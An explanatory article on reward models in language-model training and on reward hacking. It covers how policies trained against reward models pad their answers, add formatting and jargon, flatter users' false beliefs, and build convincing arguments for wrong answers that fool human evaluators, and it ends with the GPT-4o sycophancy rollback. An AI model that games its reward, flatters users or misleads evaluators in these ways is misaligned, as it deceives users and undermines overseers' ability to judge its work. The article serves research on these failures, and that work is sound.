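# Reward hacking in scalar reward models, and whether reward models that write critiques resist it

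## What is a reward model, and what does it mean to hack one?

A reward model scores a language model's answers, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that score well. Developers use reward models for tasks where a program can't check the answer as it can with code or arithmetic, such as writing a helpful explanation or a good short story. People can usually tell which of two explanations they prefer, and the reward model learns from many thousands of such choices to give each answer a numerical score. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known with the release of ChatGPT.

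A reward model's score is only a stand-in for what people want. Language models trained hard to maximize it tend to become wordier and more agreeable without becoming better, and researchers count this as reward hacking. One proposed remedy is to have the reward model write a critique of the answer before scoring it. Whether this helps depends on how the reward model produces the score and how training uses it.

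### From comparisons to scores

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models, and much later work follows the same recipe. The researchers first fine-tuned a language model on answers written by contractors. They then had contractors rank several machine-written answers to the same prompt, and trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, they trained the language model to score well with that reward model. The language model being trained is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for whatever selects the actions. Here, an action is a piece of text.

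People are often better at choosing between two answers than at writing a good one, as Sun and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*. Ranking several answers at once also yields many comparisons. The InstructGPT contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. However, these choices are not ground truth. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

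The usual reward model starts life as a language model. Its developers remove the final layer, which predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word), and put in its place a small layer that outputs a single number. The model reads the prompt and the answer together, and the new layer computes the number from the model's internal state at the last token. At first that number is meaningless. Training ties it to the comparisons through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcomes of paired contests. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

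P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ, the sigmoid, squeezes any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss, which training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice people actually made:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

If answer A scores 2.0 and answer B scores 1.0, the difference is 1.0 and σ(1.0) is 0.731, so the model puts the chance that a person prefers A at about 73%. If the person chose A, the loss is −ln 0.731, or 0.313, and training widens the gap between the scores a little. If the person chose B, the loss is −ln 0.269, or 1.313, and training pushes the scores in the opposite direction about 2.7 times as strongly.

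If the scores had been 102.0 and 101.0, every figure in this example would be the same. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so training doesn't set a zero point. The zero point can even vary between prompts, because each comparison is between answers to the same prompt. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, and warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of worth. The InstructGPT researchers shifted their reward model's scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero, which makes the scores easier to read and changes nothing else. A score of 3 carries no information about quality on its own, but when one answer scores 3 points above another to the same prompt, the model predicts, perhaps wrongly, that people would choose the higher-scoring answer 95% of the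 time.

A single score per response also cannot represent every pattern of preference. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores can match all three preferences. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) criticizes the whole approach for this limitation.

### What training does with the score

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. For InstructGPT, this algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect, so that an answer gets credit only for doing better than expected. It also limits the size of each step by no longer raising an answer's probability once it is noticeably higher than it was under the policy that wrote the answer.

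That limit applies to single steps, and many small steps can still carry a policy a long way. RLHF therefore often includes a KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting model. For a single answer, the policy receives

reward − β × log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model).

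Suppose an answer scores 2.0 and has become 20 times as likely as it was at the start. The logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, so with β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.3 and the policy receives a reward of 1.7. The penalty is used because the reward model learned from answers much like the starting model's, and its scores become less trustworthy as the policy drifts from them. Some experiments leave the penalty out. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) set it to zero in all the reinforcement learning runs in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* except those that studied the penalty itself. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) left it out by default in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* because they saw no gain from it. Their results show how a policy behaves without the penalty, and reward hacking may be milder in a commercial training run.

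Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops PPO's second network. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, eight in Liu and colleagues' experiments, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Rewards of 1, 2, 2 and 3 become −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, and so do rewards of 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1. When the answers in a group are about equally good, a gap caused only by noise in the reward model therefore changes the policy as much as a real difference would.

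Best-of-n selection doesn't change the policy's weights. The policy writes n answers, the reward model scores them, and the user gets only the highest-scoring one. Sun and van der Schaar note that the scores matter here only for how they rank the answers. This is still optimisation against the reward model. Gao and colleagues measure its strength by the KL divergence from the original policy, using the exact formula log n − (n − 1)/n. This gives 1.8 for 16 answers, 5.9 for 1,000, and about 10 for the 60,000 in their largest experiment. Because the divergence grows only logarithmically with n, best-of-n moves away from the original policy slowly as n increases.

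Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Its loss, given in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss, but replaces each answer's score with β times the logarithm of the factor by which the answer's probability has changed since the start of training. Lowering the loss makes chosen answers more likely relative to rejected ones. Ordinary DPO uses a fixed set of comparisons. In online DPO, the current policy writes new pairs of answers, a reward model or another judge picks the winner of each pair, and the policy trains on the results before writing the next batch. When the judge is a reward model, its mistakes can again compound from one batch to the next, although the policy is trained only on which answer won, not on the margin.

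### When a rising score is a hack

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, offered the first formal definition. They distinguish the true reward, which measures what the designer wants, from the proxy reward, which training actually uses. Write J(π) for the average reward that a policy π earns. The two rewards are hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

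J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) while J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

A proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally worth cleaning. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, a robot that cleans the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward, while a robot that cleans the other two rooms scores 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward. Training on the proxy would move the robot from cleaning two rooms to cleaning one. A proxy that rewards cleaning both the attic and the bedroom is safe here, because no plan that scores higher on it cleans fewer rooms.

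The definition is very strict. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Practically every learned reward model is hackable in this sense, so the definition does not separate good ones from bad. Skalse and colleagues concede that their conservative definitions weaken the practical conclusion. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward across the behaviour of a base policy, and defines hacking as occurring when optimising the proxy produces a policy with lower true reward than the base policy.

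Training experiments mostly use a looser definition, under which a policy hacks its reward model when the proxy reward keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure stagnates or falls. By this definition, a policy can be hacking while still being better than the model it started from.

Ordinary scoring errors are different from reward hacking. The InstructGPT reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside their training group 69.6% of the time. Labellers disagree among themselves nearly as often as the models missed, so many of the misses were unavoidable. Even random errors do some damage. Gao and colleagues consider the case where the proxy equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. If the noise and the true reward vary equally, an answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is, on average, only 1 point above average in true reward,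 and the other point is noise. True reward still rises with the proxy, but more slowly, so this simple kind of noise cannot explain a fall in true reward.

An error in a reward model becomes a hack when the policy repeatedly produces outputs that trigger it. For example, a reward model might score one confident wrong answer too high, and training might then make the policy sound confident in all its answers, whether or not the facts support them. The policy doesn't need to intend this, because the training algorithm reinforces whatever scored well. Static accuracy, meaning agreement with reference labels on a fixed set of answers, is therefore weak evidence that a reward model is safe to use in training. A reward model may judge nine test pairs in ten correctly but misjudge the tenth because of a pattern that the policy will later produce on every prompt.

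An undertrained policy can also give poor answers, but its proxy reward is low too, and more training may well improve both. More training is the wrong fix when the policy is hacking the reward model. Telling the two cases apart requires measuring quality independently of the proxy at many points during training, and collecting that many human judgements is expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore use a large model, the gold evaluator, in place of people. It labels the comparisons used to train smaller proxy reward models, then scores the policy throughout training without supplying any of its reward. However, the gold evaluator is also a model, so a policy can end up exploiting it too, as some did in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

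### Numbers, verdicts and critiques

The reward model described so far is a scalar reward model, which outputs a single number from a trained output layer and writes no text. Such models remain common in research. For example, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) fitted these layers to language models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold evaluator.

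A generative reward model, or judge, keeps the language model's ordinary output layer and gives its verdict as text. Its input contains the prompt, the answer and some grading rules, and its output is a grade, or the name of the better answer if there are two to compare. The simplest kind, an answer-only judge, writes nothing but the verdict. Liu and colleagues trained several of these to output a whole number from 0 to 9. They computed the reward by averaging the possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each, instead of using the written digit. A judge that gave 60% to 7 and 40% to 8 would therefore produce a reward of 7.4. Used this way, an answer-only judge is hard to distinguish from a scalar reward model, because both read the answer once and return a decimal number without writing any reasoning.

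A reasoning judge writes an assessment of an answer's merits and faults, called a critique, before giving its verdict. The critique is meant to make the judge harder to trick. Writing one for every answer the policy produces takes considerable computing power. Liu and colleagues report that the judge can need at least as much as the policy.

A generative reward model therefore does not necessarily write a critique, though the field's terms make this easy to miss. Lambert treats generative reward modelling and "LLM-as-a-judge" as one subject, and the sample instructions he reprints do ask for a short explanation before the verdict. Liu and colleagues use "LLM-judge" for both reward models and judges, including those that explain nothing. A study that compares a scalar reward model with a reasoning judge changes both the form of the output and the presence of reasoning, so if the reasoning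 judge does better, either could be responsible. An answer-only judge built from the same language model and trained on the same labels is the control that separates the two effects.

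## Why do reward models trained on human preferences favour long and agreeable answers?

A reward model may score long answers highly because the people who labelled its training data wanted longer answers. Or the longer answers in that data may have tended to be better in other ways, so that length correlated with being preferred without causing it. Training can also turn a weak correlation into a strong one, since a model can measure length far more easily than it can check an explanation. The same three possibilities apply to lists, bold type and agreement with the user, and each calls for a different response. If raters really want longer answers, the reward model is working as intended. If length merely correlates with quality in the data, developers need better comparisons. If training has strengthened the correlation, they need to make the model rely on other features.

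### How a small preference becomes a large reward

Suppose that in the training data an answer about 100 words longer than its rival wins 60% of the time, and that a reward model reads nothing but length. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the model fits the data best when it scores the longer answer higher by

ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405.

If each additional 100 words raises the reward by 0.405, 500 words of padding raise it by about 2.0. Since σ(2.0) is 0.88, the model predicts that people would choose the padded answer 88% of the time.

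This result assumes that reward keeps rising at the same rate as answers get longer. Raters who like an extra 100 words may not care about the next 100, and may resent the 300 after that. If the benefit of length stopped at 100 words, the reward for the 500 words should be only 0.405, which predicts a win rate of 60%. Comparisons between answers of similar length fit both cases equally well, but a policy in training soon writes answers long enough for the difference to matter.

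The example also assumes that the model uses only length. A model that also used content could attribute part of the 60% to the extra information in the longer answers, and would then reward padding less. However, the loss gives the model only a limited push to learn this, because each comparison changes the weights in proportion to the probability that the model still gives to the wrong answer. That probability starts at 0.5 for every pair. Once the model gives a much longer winner an 88% chance, it falls to 0.12, so the pair changes the weights only about a quarter as much and teaches the model little about what else made that answer better. Pairs in which the longer answer lost change the weights more, but there are fewer of them, and they may share no simple feature that the model could learn.

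### How much of the reward was length?

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how answer length changed when they trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO against scalar reward models on three datasets. WebGPT contains 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to open questions. Stack contains technical questions from Stack Exchange and treats the answer with more upvotes as the better one. RLCD contains pairs of conversational replies and no human labels. A language model wrote both replies, and the loser is the one it was instructed to make unhelpful, for instance. Training lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

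Singhal and colleagues estimated how much of the rise in reward came from length by sorting answers into bins 20 tokens wide and comparing answers from before and after training within each bin. The gain within bins, which length can't explain, was 2.0% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27.2% on RLCD and 53.4% on Stack. The Stack answers were already close to the length limit before training, so they had less room to gain reward by getting longer. The WebGPT figure is less certain than it looks, because the trained policy's answers were so much longer than the starting model's that few bins contained both. The figure was 15.1% with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the lengths closer together. The method also attributes to length any reward for useful detail in longer answers, so these figures don't measure how much of the added text was padding.

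Singhal and colleagues then replaced the learned reward model with a formula, 1 − |length/target − 1|, which is highest when an answer matches a target length. The targets were 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. They compared the resulting policies with the starting model on 500 prompts per dataset, using simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models. They also tested taking the longest of eight answers from the starting model, with no training.

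| Win rate against the starting model | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of eight answers, no training | 48% | 57% | 52% |

With 500 prompts, the sampling error is about two percentage points, so the learned reward models had no measurable advantage over the formula.

The simulated annotators responded to more than length. On WebGPT, the policy trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time, while the longest of eight answers sampled without this training averaged 141 tokens and won 48%. Without the KL penalty, the length-trained answers grew to 167 tokens and their win rate fell to 53%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty stopped the policy from reaching the target length by repeating itself, so it had to add description instead.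 The finding counts against the reward models more than against the policies. Some policies did improve by these annotators' standards, but the reward models had learned little that a length target couldn't replace.

None of the remedies the researchers tried worked on all three datasets. During PPO, they tried a stronger KL penalty, a length penalty, discarding long answers and rescaling the rewards. Answers were usually shorter than with ordinary PPO but still longer than the starting model's, and several runs failed to raise the reward at all. Rescaling the rewards worked best on WebGPT, where it cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128, and the shorter answers still won 49% of comparisons with those from ordinary PPO.

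Changing the reward model's training data had larger effects, both good and bad. One method removed pairs until longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. On Stack, this lowered the correlation between reward and length from 0.55 to −0.09, and the resulting policy beat ordinary PPO 57% of the time with answers of only 148 tokens. On WebGPT, the same method left the reward model with 52.6% accuracy, barely better than chance, and on RLCD the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62. Another method added pairs whose losing answer was taken from a different prompt. It kept the reward models as accurate as before and lowered the correlation by a third to a half, but it improved the policy only on Stack.

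The labels favoured length only slightly. Always choosing the longer answer matches them 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. Yet the reward model trained on WebGPT, the most balanced of the three datasets, produced the scores most strongly correlated with length (0.72). Singhal and colleagues tracked the model's confidence on each training pair and found that it stayed near zero for most pairs. When the model was confident, it had usually picked the longer answer, whether or not it was right. This is good evidence for the shortcut explanation, that the model learned to rely on length from a small number of easy pairs and learned little from the rest.

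These results come from 2023 experiments with small models and a WebGPT reward model that was right only 61.5% of the time. Researchers have since built reward models with a separate output that captures the effect of length. They have also tested newer scalar models and still find the same fault, along with several others.

### Padding, jargon and lists

Longer answers differ from shorter ones in many ways, so a dataset of ordinary answers can't show whether people like length itself. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) therefore used pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to be longer, more structured, heavier in jargon, more agreeable or vaguer, then rewrote the result to remove that feature, so that both versions in the pair were GPT-4o rewrites. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and four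 scalar reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters scored the same pairs. All four models had been trained on the Skywork collection, a public dataset used to train many strong open reward models.

The reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. Across the five features, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Some of these conflicts come from noise in the human votes, since individual judges agreed with the majority only 72% to 86% of the time, depending on the feature. That noise would not explain why the models chose padding and jargon so much more often than people did.

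With lists, by contrast, the reward models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time and people chose it about as often, so the models had learned what raters wanted. A policy that puts everything in lists may still annoy its users, because judges who see one pair at a time don't see how often the policy uses lists.

Preference labels can favour a feature that people tend to reject when they compare similar answers, such as jargon. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork training pairs, when only one answer contained jargon, the label favoured it 54.4% of the time. When people compared two similar answers, one with added jargon, they chose the one with jargon only 20.9% of the time. In ordinary answers, technical terms probably often accompany expert content, so a reward model trained only on the labels may learn to reward the terms themselves. Bharadwaj and colleagues also suggest that people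 notice a feature more when it's the only difference between two answers.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, studied formatting in more detail. In about 50,000 votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models, the winning answers averaged 192 words and the losing ones 160. Lists appeared in 39% of winners and 32% of losers, and bold type in 7.6% of winners and 4.5% of losers. The gap in bold type was wider in a collection of GPT-4's verdicts on the AlpacaEval benchmark, where it appeared in 43% of winners and 17% of losers. Developers who replace human labels with a model's verdicts may therefore be training on a stronger bias.

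Zhang and colleagues also measured how much biased data it takes to bias a reward model. They removed formatted answers from a preference dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. Given pairs that were identical except for formatting, this model chose the version with a list 51.0% of the time and the version with bold type 57.5% of the time. They then added pairs that differed only in formatting, with the formatted answer labelled as the winner. When such pairs made up 0.7% of the data, at most about 500 pairs, the preference for lists rose to 77.5% and the preference for bold type to 88.0%.

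Such a small number of pairs was enough partly because of the experiment's design. When two answers differ only in bold type, the model can lower its loss on that pair only by rewarding bold type. The filtered dataset also had no pairs that favoured plain text, whereas an ordinary dataset would have some. Still, the policies trained with these reward models picked up the bias. Those trained with ordinary DPO used bold type and lists more often than the starting model, and online DPO and PPO increased the use further. Deleting every formatted answer from the training data is also impractical, because doing so removed 57% of the pairs and left a less accurate reward model.

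### Agreement with the user

In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back a version of GPT-4o for being sycophantic. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy as endorsing a user's false belief, since agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. Labellers may prefer answers that agree with the user because users are often right, and a reward model trained on their labels can learn to reward agreement even when the user is wrong.

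In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for a preference for agreeable answers in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and fitted a logistic regression to predict the human choice from these features. The regression was right 71.3% of the time on new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also increased that chance.

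They then tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive, sycophantic answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. The bare correction gave no explanation, so this preference may partly reflect a taste for detail. When the correction explained the mistake, the reward model usually preferred it, but still chose the sycophantic answer 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Each sycophantic answer was the best of 4,096 attempts, so the test shows how the reward model scores skilled flattery, which a policy might produce after long training. Human raters also chose the explained correction less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access, so they went by what sounded right, and might have chosen differently if they could have checked.

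Stronger optimisation against this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Best-of-n selection from up to 32 answers made the policy less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During reinforcement learning, the policy repeated these attribution mistakes more often and gave warmer feedback on texts that users said they liked. The policy was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so the reward model can't be the only source.

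A newer study found a modest preference for agreement in human data. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. Raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. Ties were the most common outcome in all three. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. The 59% is close to the 60% in the length example, so even this modest preference could have a large effect on a reward model.

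Much of this preference was reasonable. In HH-RLHF, the difference was 14.5 points when the user had made a valid factual claim and 3.4 points when the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal one. But Chatbot Arena voters favoured agreement with invalid claims of that kind by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly disfavoured it. The preference evidently depends on who the raters are and what they are asked to judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that raters may have good reason to prefer agreement when a dataset is full of valid claims, but a model trained on their labels may still learn to favour agreement in general. They trained no reward model on the labels, so this is a conjecture, although the length results make it plausible.

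### Is the scalar output at fault, or the labels?

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), proposes a general explanation called the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. People care about many features of an answer, including truth, tone and safety. A reward model reduces these to a low-dimensional score, usually a single number, so very different answers, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one, can receive the same score. Features that are easy to detect, which the survey calls "survivor features", survive this reduction better than subtle ones. The survey's examples include length and agreement. Training then pushes the policy towards these features because adding them is easier than improving the substance. The survey also argues that policies and reward models adapt to each other over repeated training, often in ways that preserve their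 shared blind spots.

The hypothesis conflates the claim that one number is too narrow to express quality with the claim that reward models learn the wrong number. In the survey's notation, the true reward is also a single number, computed from the same large set of features. Unless preferences are circular, a single score could rank every pair of answers as careful raters would, and a policy could raise that score only by writing better answers. So using a single number can't be the whole problem. The problem depends on which features the reward model keeps, which in turn depends on the labels and on what is easy to learn. The hypothesis can also account for almost any hack after the fact, from padding to an agent that rewrites its own software tests, so it needs a prediction that could turn out false.

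Researchers could test whether the scalar output or the labels cause the bias towards padded answers by varying the two separately. They could train several reward models from the same language model on the same comparisons: one that gives a single score, one that gives several scores, one that gives only a written verdict, and one that writes a critique before judging. They could then measure how often each model chose a padded answer over the original, and repeat the experiment with labels that penalised padding. If the scalar output causes the bias, the scalar model should favour padding more than the others under the original labels, and better labels should help it only a little. If the labels cause it, all the models should favour padding under the original labels and improve with the better ones.

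No study covered here runs the whole experiment, but several changed the data while keeping a scalar output, and the bias usually changed too. Balancing the Stack comparisons removed the correlation with length, and adding a few hundred pairs made Zhang and colleagues' reward model strongly favour lists. Bharadwaj and colleagues added length, jargon or vagueness to the losing answers in some training pairs, then trained the reward models further on these pairs. The models then chose padded answers 45.2% of the time, down from 60.1%, and answers with jargon about 23% of the time, down from 47.5% and close to the human figure of 20.9%. Accuracy on RewardBench, a fixed benchmark for reward models, fell by only about 0.9%. However, the tests were small. Repairing length alone reduced disagreement with people by 3.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 17.8 points to a rise of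 11.0.

The labels don't explain all of the bias. Balancing barely changed the RLCD reward model, and Zhang and colleagues' model slightly favoured bold type even though its training data contained none. Such biases may come from the underlying language model, or the reward model may learn them from features that resemble the ones the researchers removed.

Models without a scalar output show similar biases. Zhang and colleagues found that a generative reward model with 8 billion parameters chose the version with bold type 99% of the time and the version with a list 89% of the time, compared with 96% and 69% for a scalar model of the same size. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that three commercial language models acting as judges chose the more agreeable answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The scalar reward models in that study chose it slightly less often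 than people did. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the output format, because the models had different training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues also told the commercial judges to give their verdict before a brief justification, so the result is weak evidence about judges that write a critique before deciding.

A judge can even pick up a bias from its instructions, with no human labels involved. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading instructions for 20 values, such as supportiveness, chosen as likely to encourage sycophancy. The instructions for "social harmony" were to reward answers that avoided contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. The researchers trained a small policy with GRPO under each set of instructions, and another under instructions that favoured the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, the policies trained to promote the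 values agreed inappropriately with users 39.9% of the time, against 36.9% for those trained on the opposites. The gap was small but had grown throughout training. With 20 values chosen at random, the effect went in both directions.

A reward model that learns to write critiques from the same comparisons also learns from the errors in their labels. If it is rewarded for picking the labelled winner and the raters chose a padded answer, training favours critiques that praise the answer's thoroughness over critiques that object to its padding. Writing a critique before the verdict might still reduce the model's reliance on length and agreeableness, because the critique has to address the answer's content, but the model cannot tell which labels the raters would take back.

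## What happens when a language model is trained hard against such a reward model?

A policy trained against a scalar reward model usually improves for a while and then gets worse, even as its reward keeps rising. It often gets the extra reward mainly by writing longer answers, but it can use any flaw in the reward model that it can exploit on many prompts. Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall in detail, and other researchers have since looked for it in human judgements.

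### When more training makes answers worse

Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold evaluator, in place of human labellers. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the winner, and kept a tenth of the pairs for testing. They trained proxy reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n selection or PPO.

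In one example, the policy answered the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" many times, and a 12-million-parameter proxy picked the answer it scored highest. From 10 attempts, it picked "A sponge", which the gold evaluator scored at 0.48. From 100 attempts, it picked a description of a tornado full of debris, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. From 30,000 attempts, it picked an answer about potholes, which the gold evaluator scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge answer. The gold scores therefore aren't always a good measure of quality.

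Single prompts are erratic like this, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and set the starting model's gold score to zero. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the gold score well:

best-of-n: gold = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: gold = d(a − b ln d)

The constant a sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and b sets how soon the gains wear off. Both depend on the reward model and the optimisation method.

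Suppose that a = 1 and b = 0.5 in the second formula, values invented to show the shape of the curve. The slope is then 0.5 − 0.5 ln d, which reaches zero when ln d = 1, so the gold score peaks at 1.36 when d = 2.72 (a KL divergence of 7.4). If training continues to d = 7.39 (a KL divergence of 54.6), the gold score falls back to zero and the policy is no better than the model it started from. Meanwhile, the proxy reward keeps rising roughly in proportion to d.

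Changing the constants moves the peak but doesn't remove it. The gold score always returns to zero at four times the KL divergence of the peak in the first formula, and at about 7.4 times in the second. Gao and colleagues didn't derive the formulas from theory, but tried several and kept the best. The second can't be right near the start of training, where its slope is infinite. But they chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

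Larger reward models did better. In reinforcement learning, b fell as the reward model grew, while a stayed about the same. If b falls from 0.5 to 0.4 in the example, the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of 20.1 instead of 7.4, and its peak value rises from 1.36 to 1.79. A larger reward model therefore lets the policy improve more before the gold score starts to fall, but the score still falls eventually as long as b is above zero.

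More data also helped. Training on four times as many comparisons made a large difference, but repeating the same comparisons four times made none. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues also found weak support for their suspicion that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size and training data. However, the conditions were close to ideal for static accuracy, because the same gold evaluator labelled both the training and the test pairs and never contradicted itself.

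Gao and colleagues found that the gold scores of a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and a 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation. These results suggest that a larger policy doesn't find a reward model's flaws sooner, which is reassuring, but they cover only two sizes of policy from 2022. Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may not hold for a policy capable of deliberately manipulating its reward model.

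Gao and colleagues mostly attribute the decline to answers unlike those the reward model was built to judge, such as answers much longer than any in its training data. On this account, b measures how badly the reward model misjudges unfamiliar answers. Random noise in the proxy wouldn't explain the decline, because it would slow the gains without reversing them. Policies trained against answer-only judges show the same rise and fall, so the pattern doesn't require a scalar output layer.

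The experiment leaves out mistakes in the labels. If people reward confident errors, a gold evaluator trained on their choices may reward them too, and the experiment would record an increase in confident errors as an improvement.

### Can people tell?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes wrong answers harder for people to catch in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In two experiments, they used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter policy to answer questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. One experiment used a reward model built from human judgements of such arguments, and the other used one built from Chatbot Arena votes. In a third experiment, a different policy wrote programs and earned a reward for each one that passed two simple tests.

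They then hired 35 readers and 10 programmers to judge the results on 250 questions per task. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, while the programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. To make the results before and after training comparable, the researchers measured how often people approved wrong answers using only the questions that the policy got wrong both times.

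| Source of the reward | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training | Change in approval of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model built from judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Two simple program tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

The policies got barely more answers right after training in any of the three experiments. Before training, a policy arguing for a wrong answer would often contradict itself or cite irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. When Wen and colleagues rewarded policies for correct answers instead, people approved far fewer of their mistakes, which suggests that the flawed rewards were the cause.

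Only the first two experiments involved a learned reward model, and the whole study is now in dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may account for much of the result, because the bugs made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to hack. They corrected one of the experiments and found no support for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human feedback gives a policy an incentive to mislead people.

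The original paper's summary of the training data lists the question, the options and the argument as inputs to the first reward model, but not the passage. This may be shorthand, but if the reward model was not given the passage, it could not tell real quotations from invented ones and could reward an argument only for how it sounded. The study would then show what happens when a reward model lacks the evidence it needs, which is a narrower finding than the title suggests. Until someone repeats the corrected experiment more widely, the percentages in the table are best read as a warning about what could happen.

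OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update to ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A longer post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

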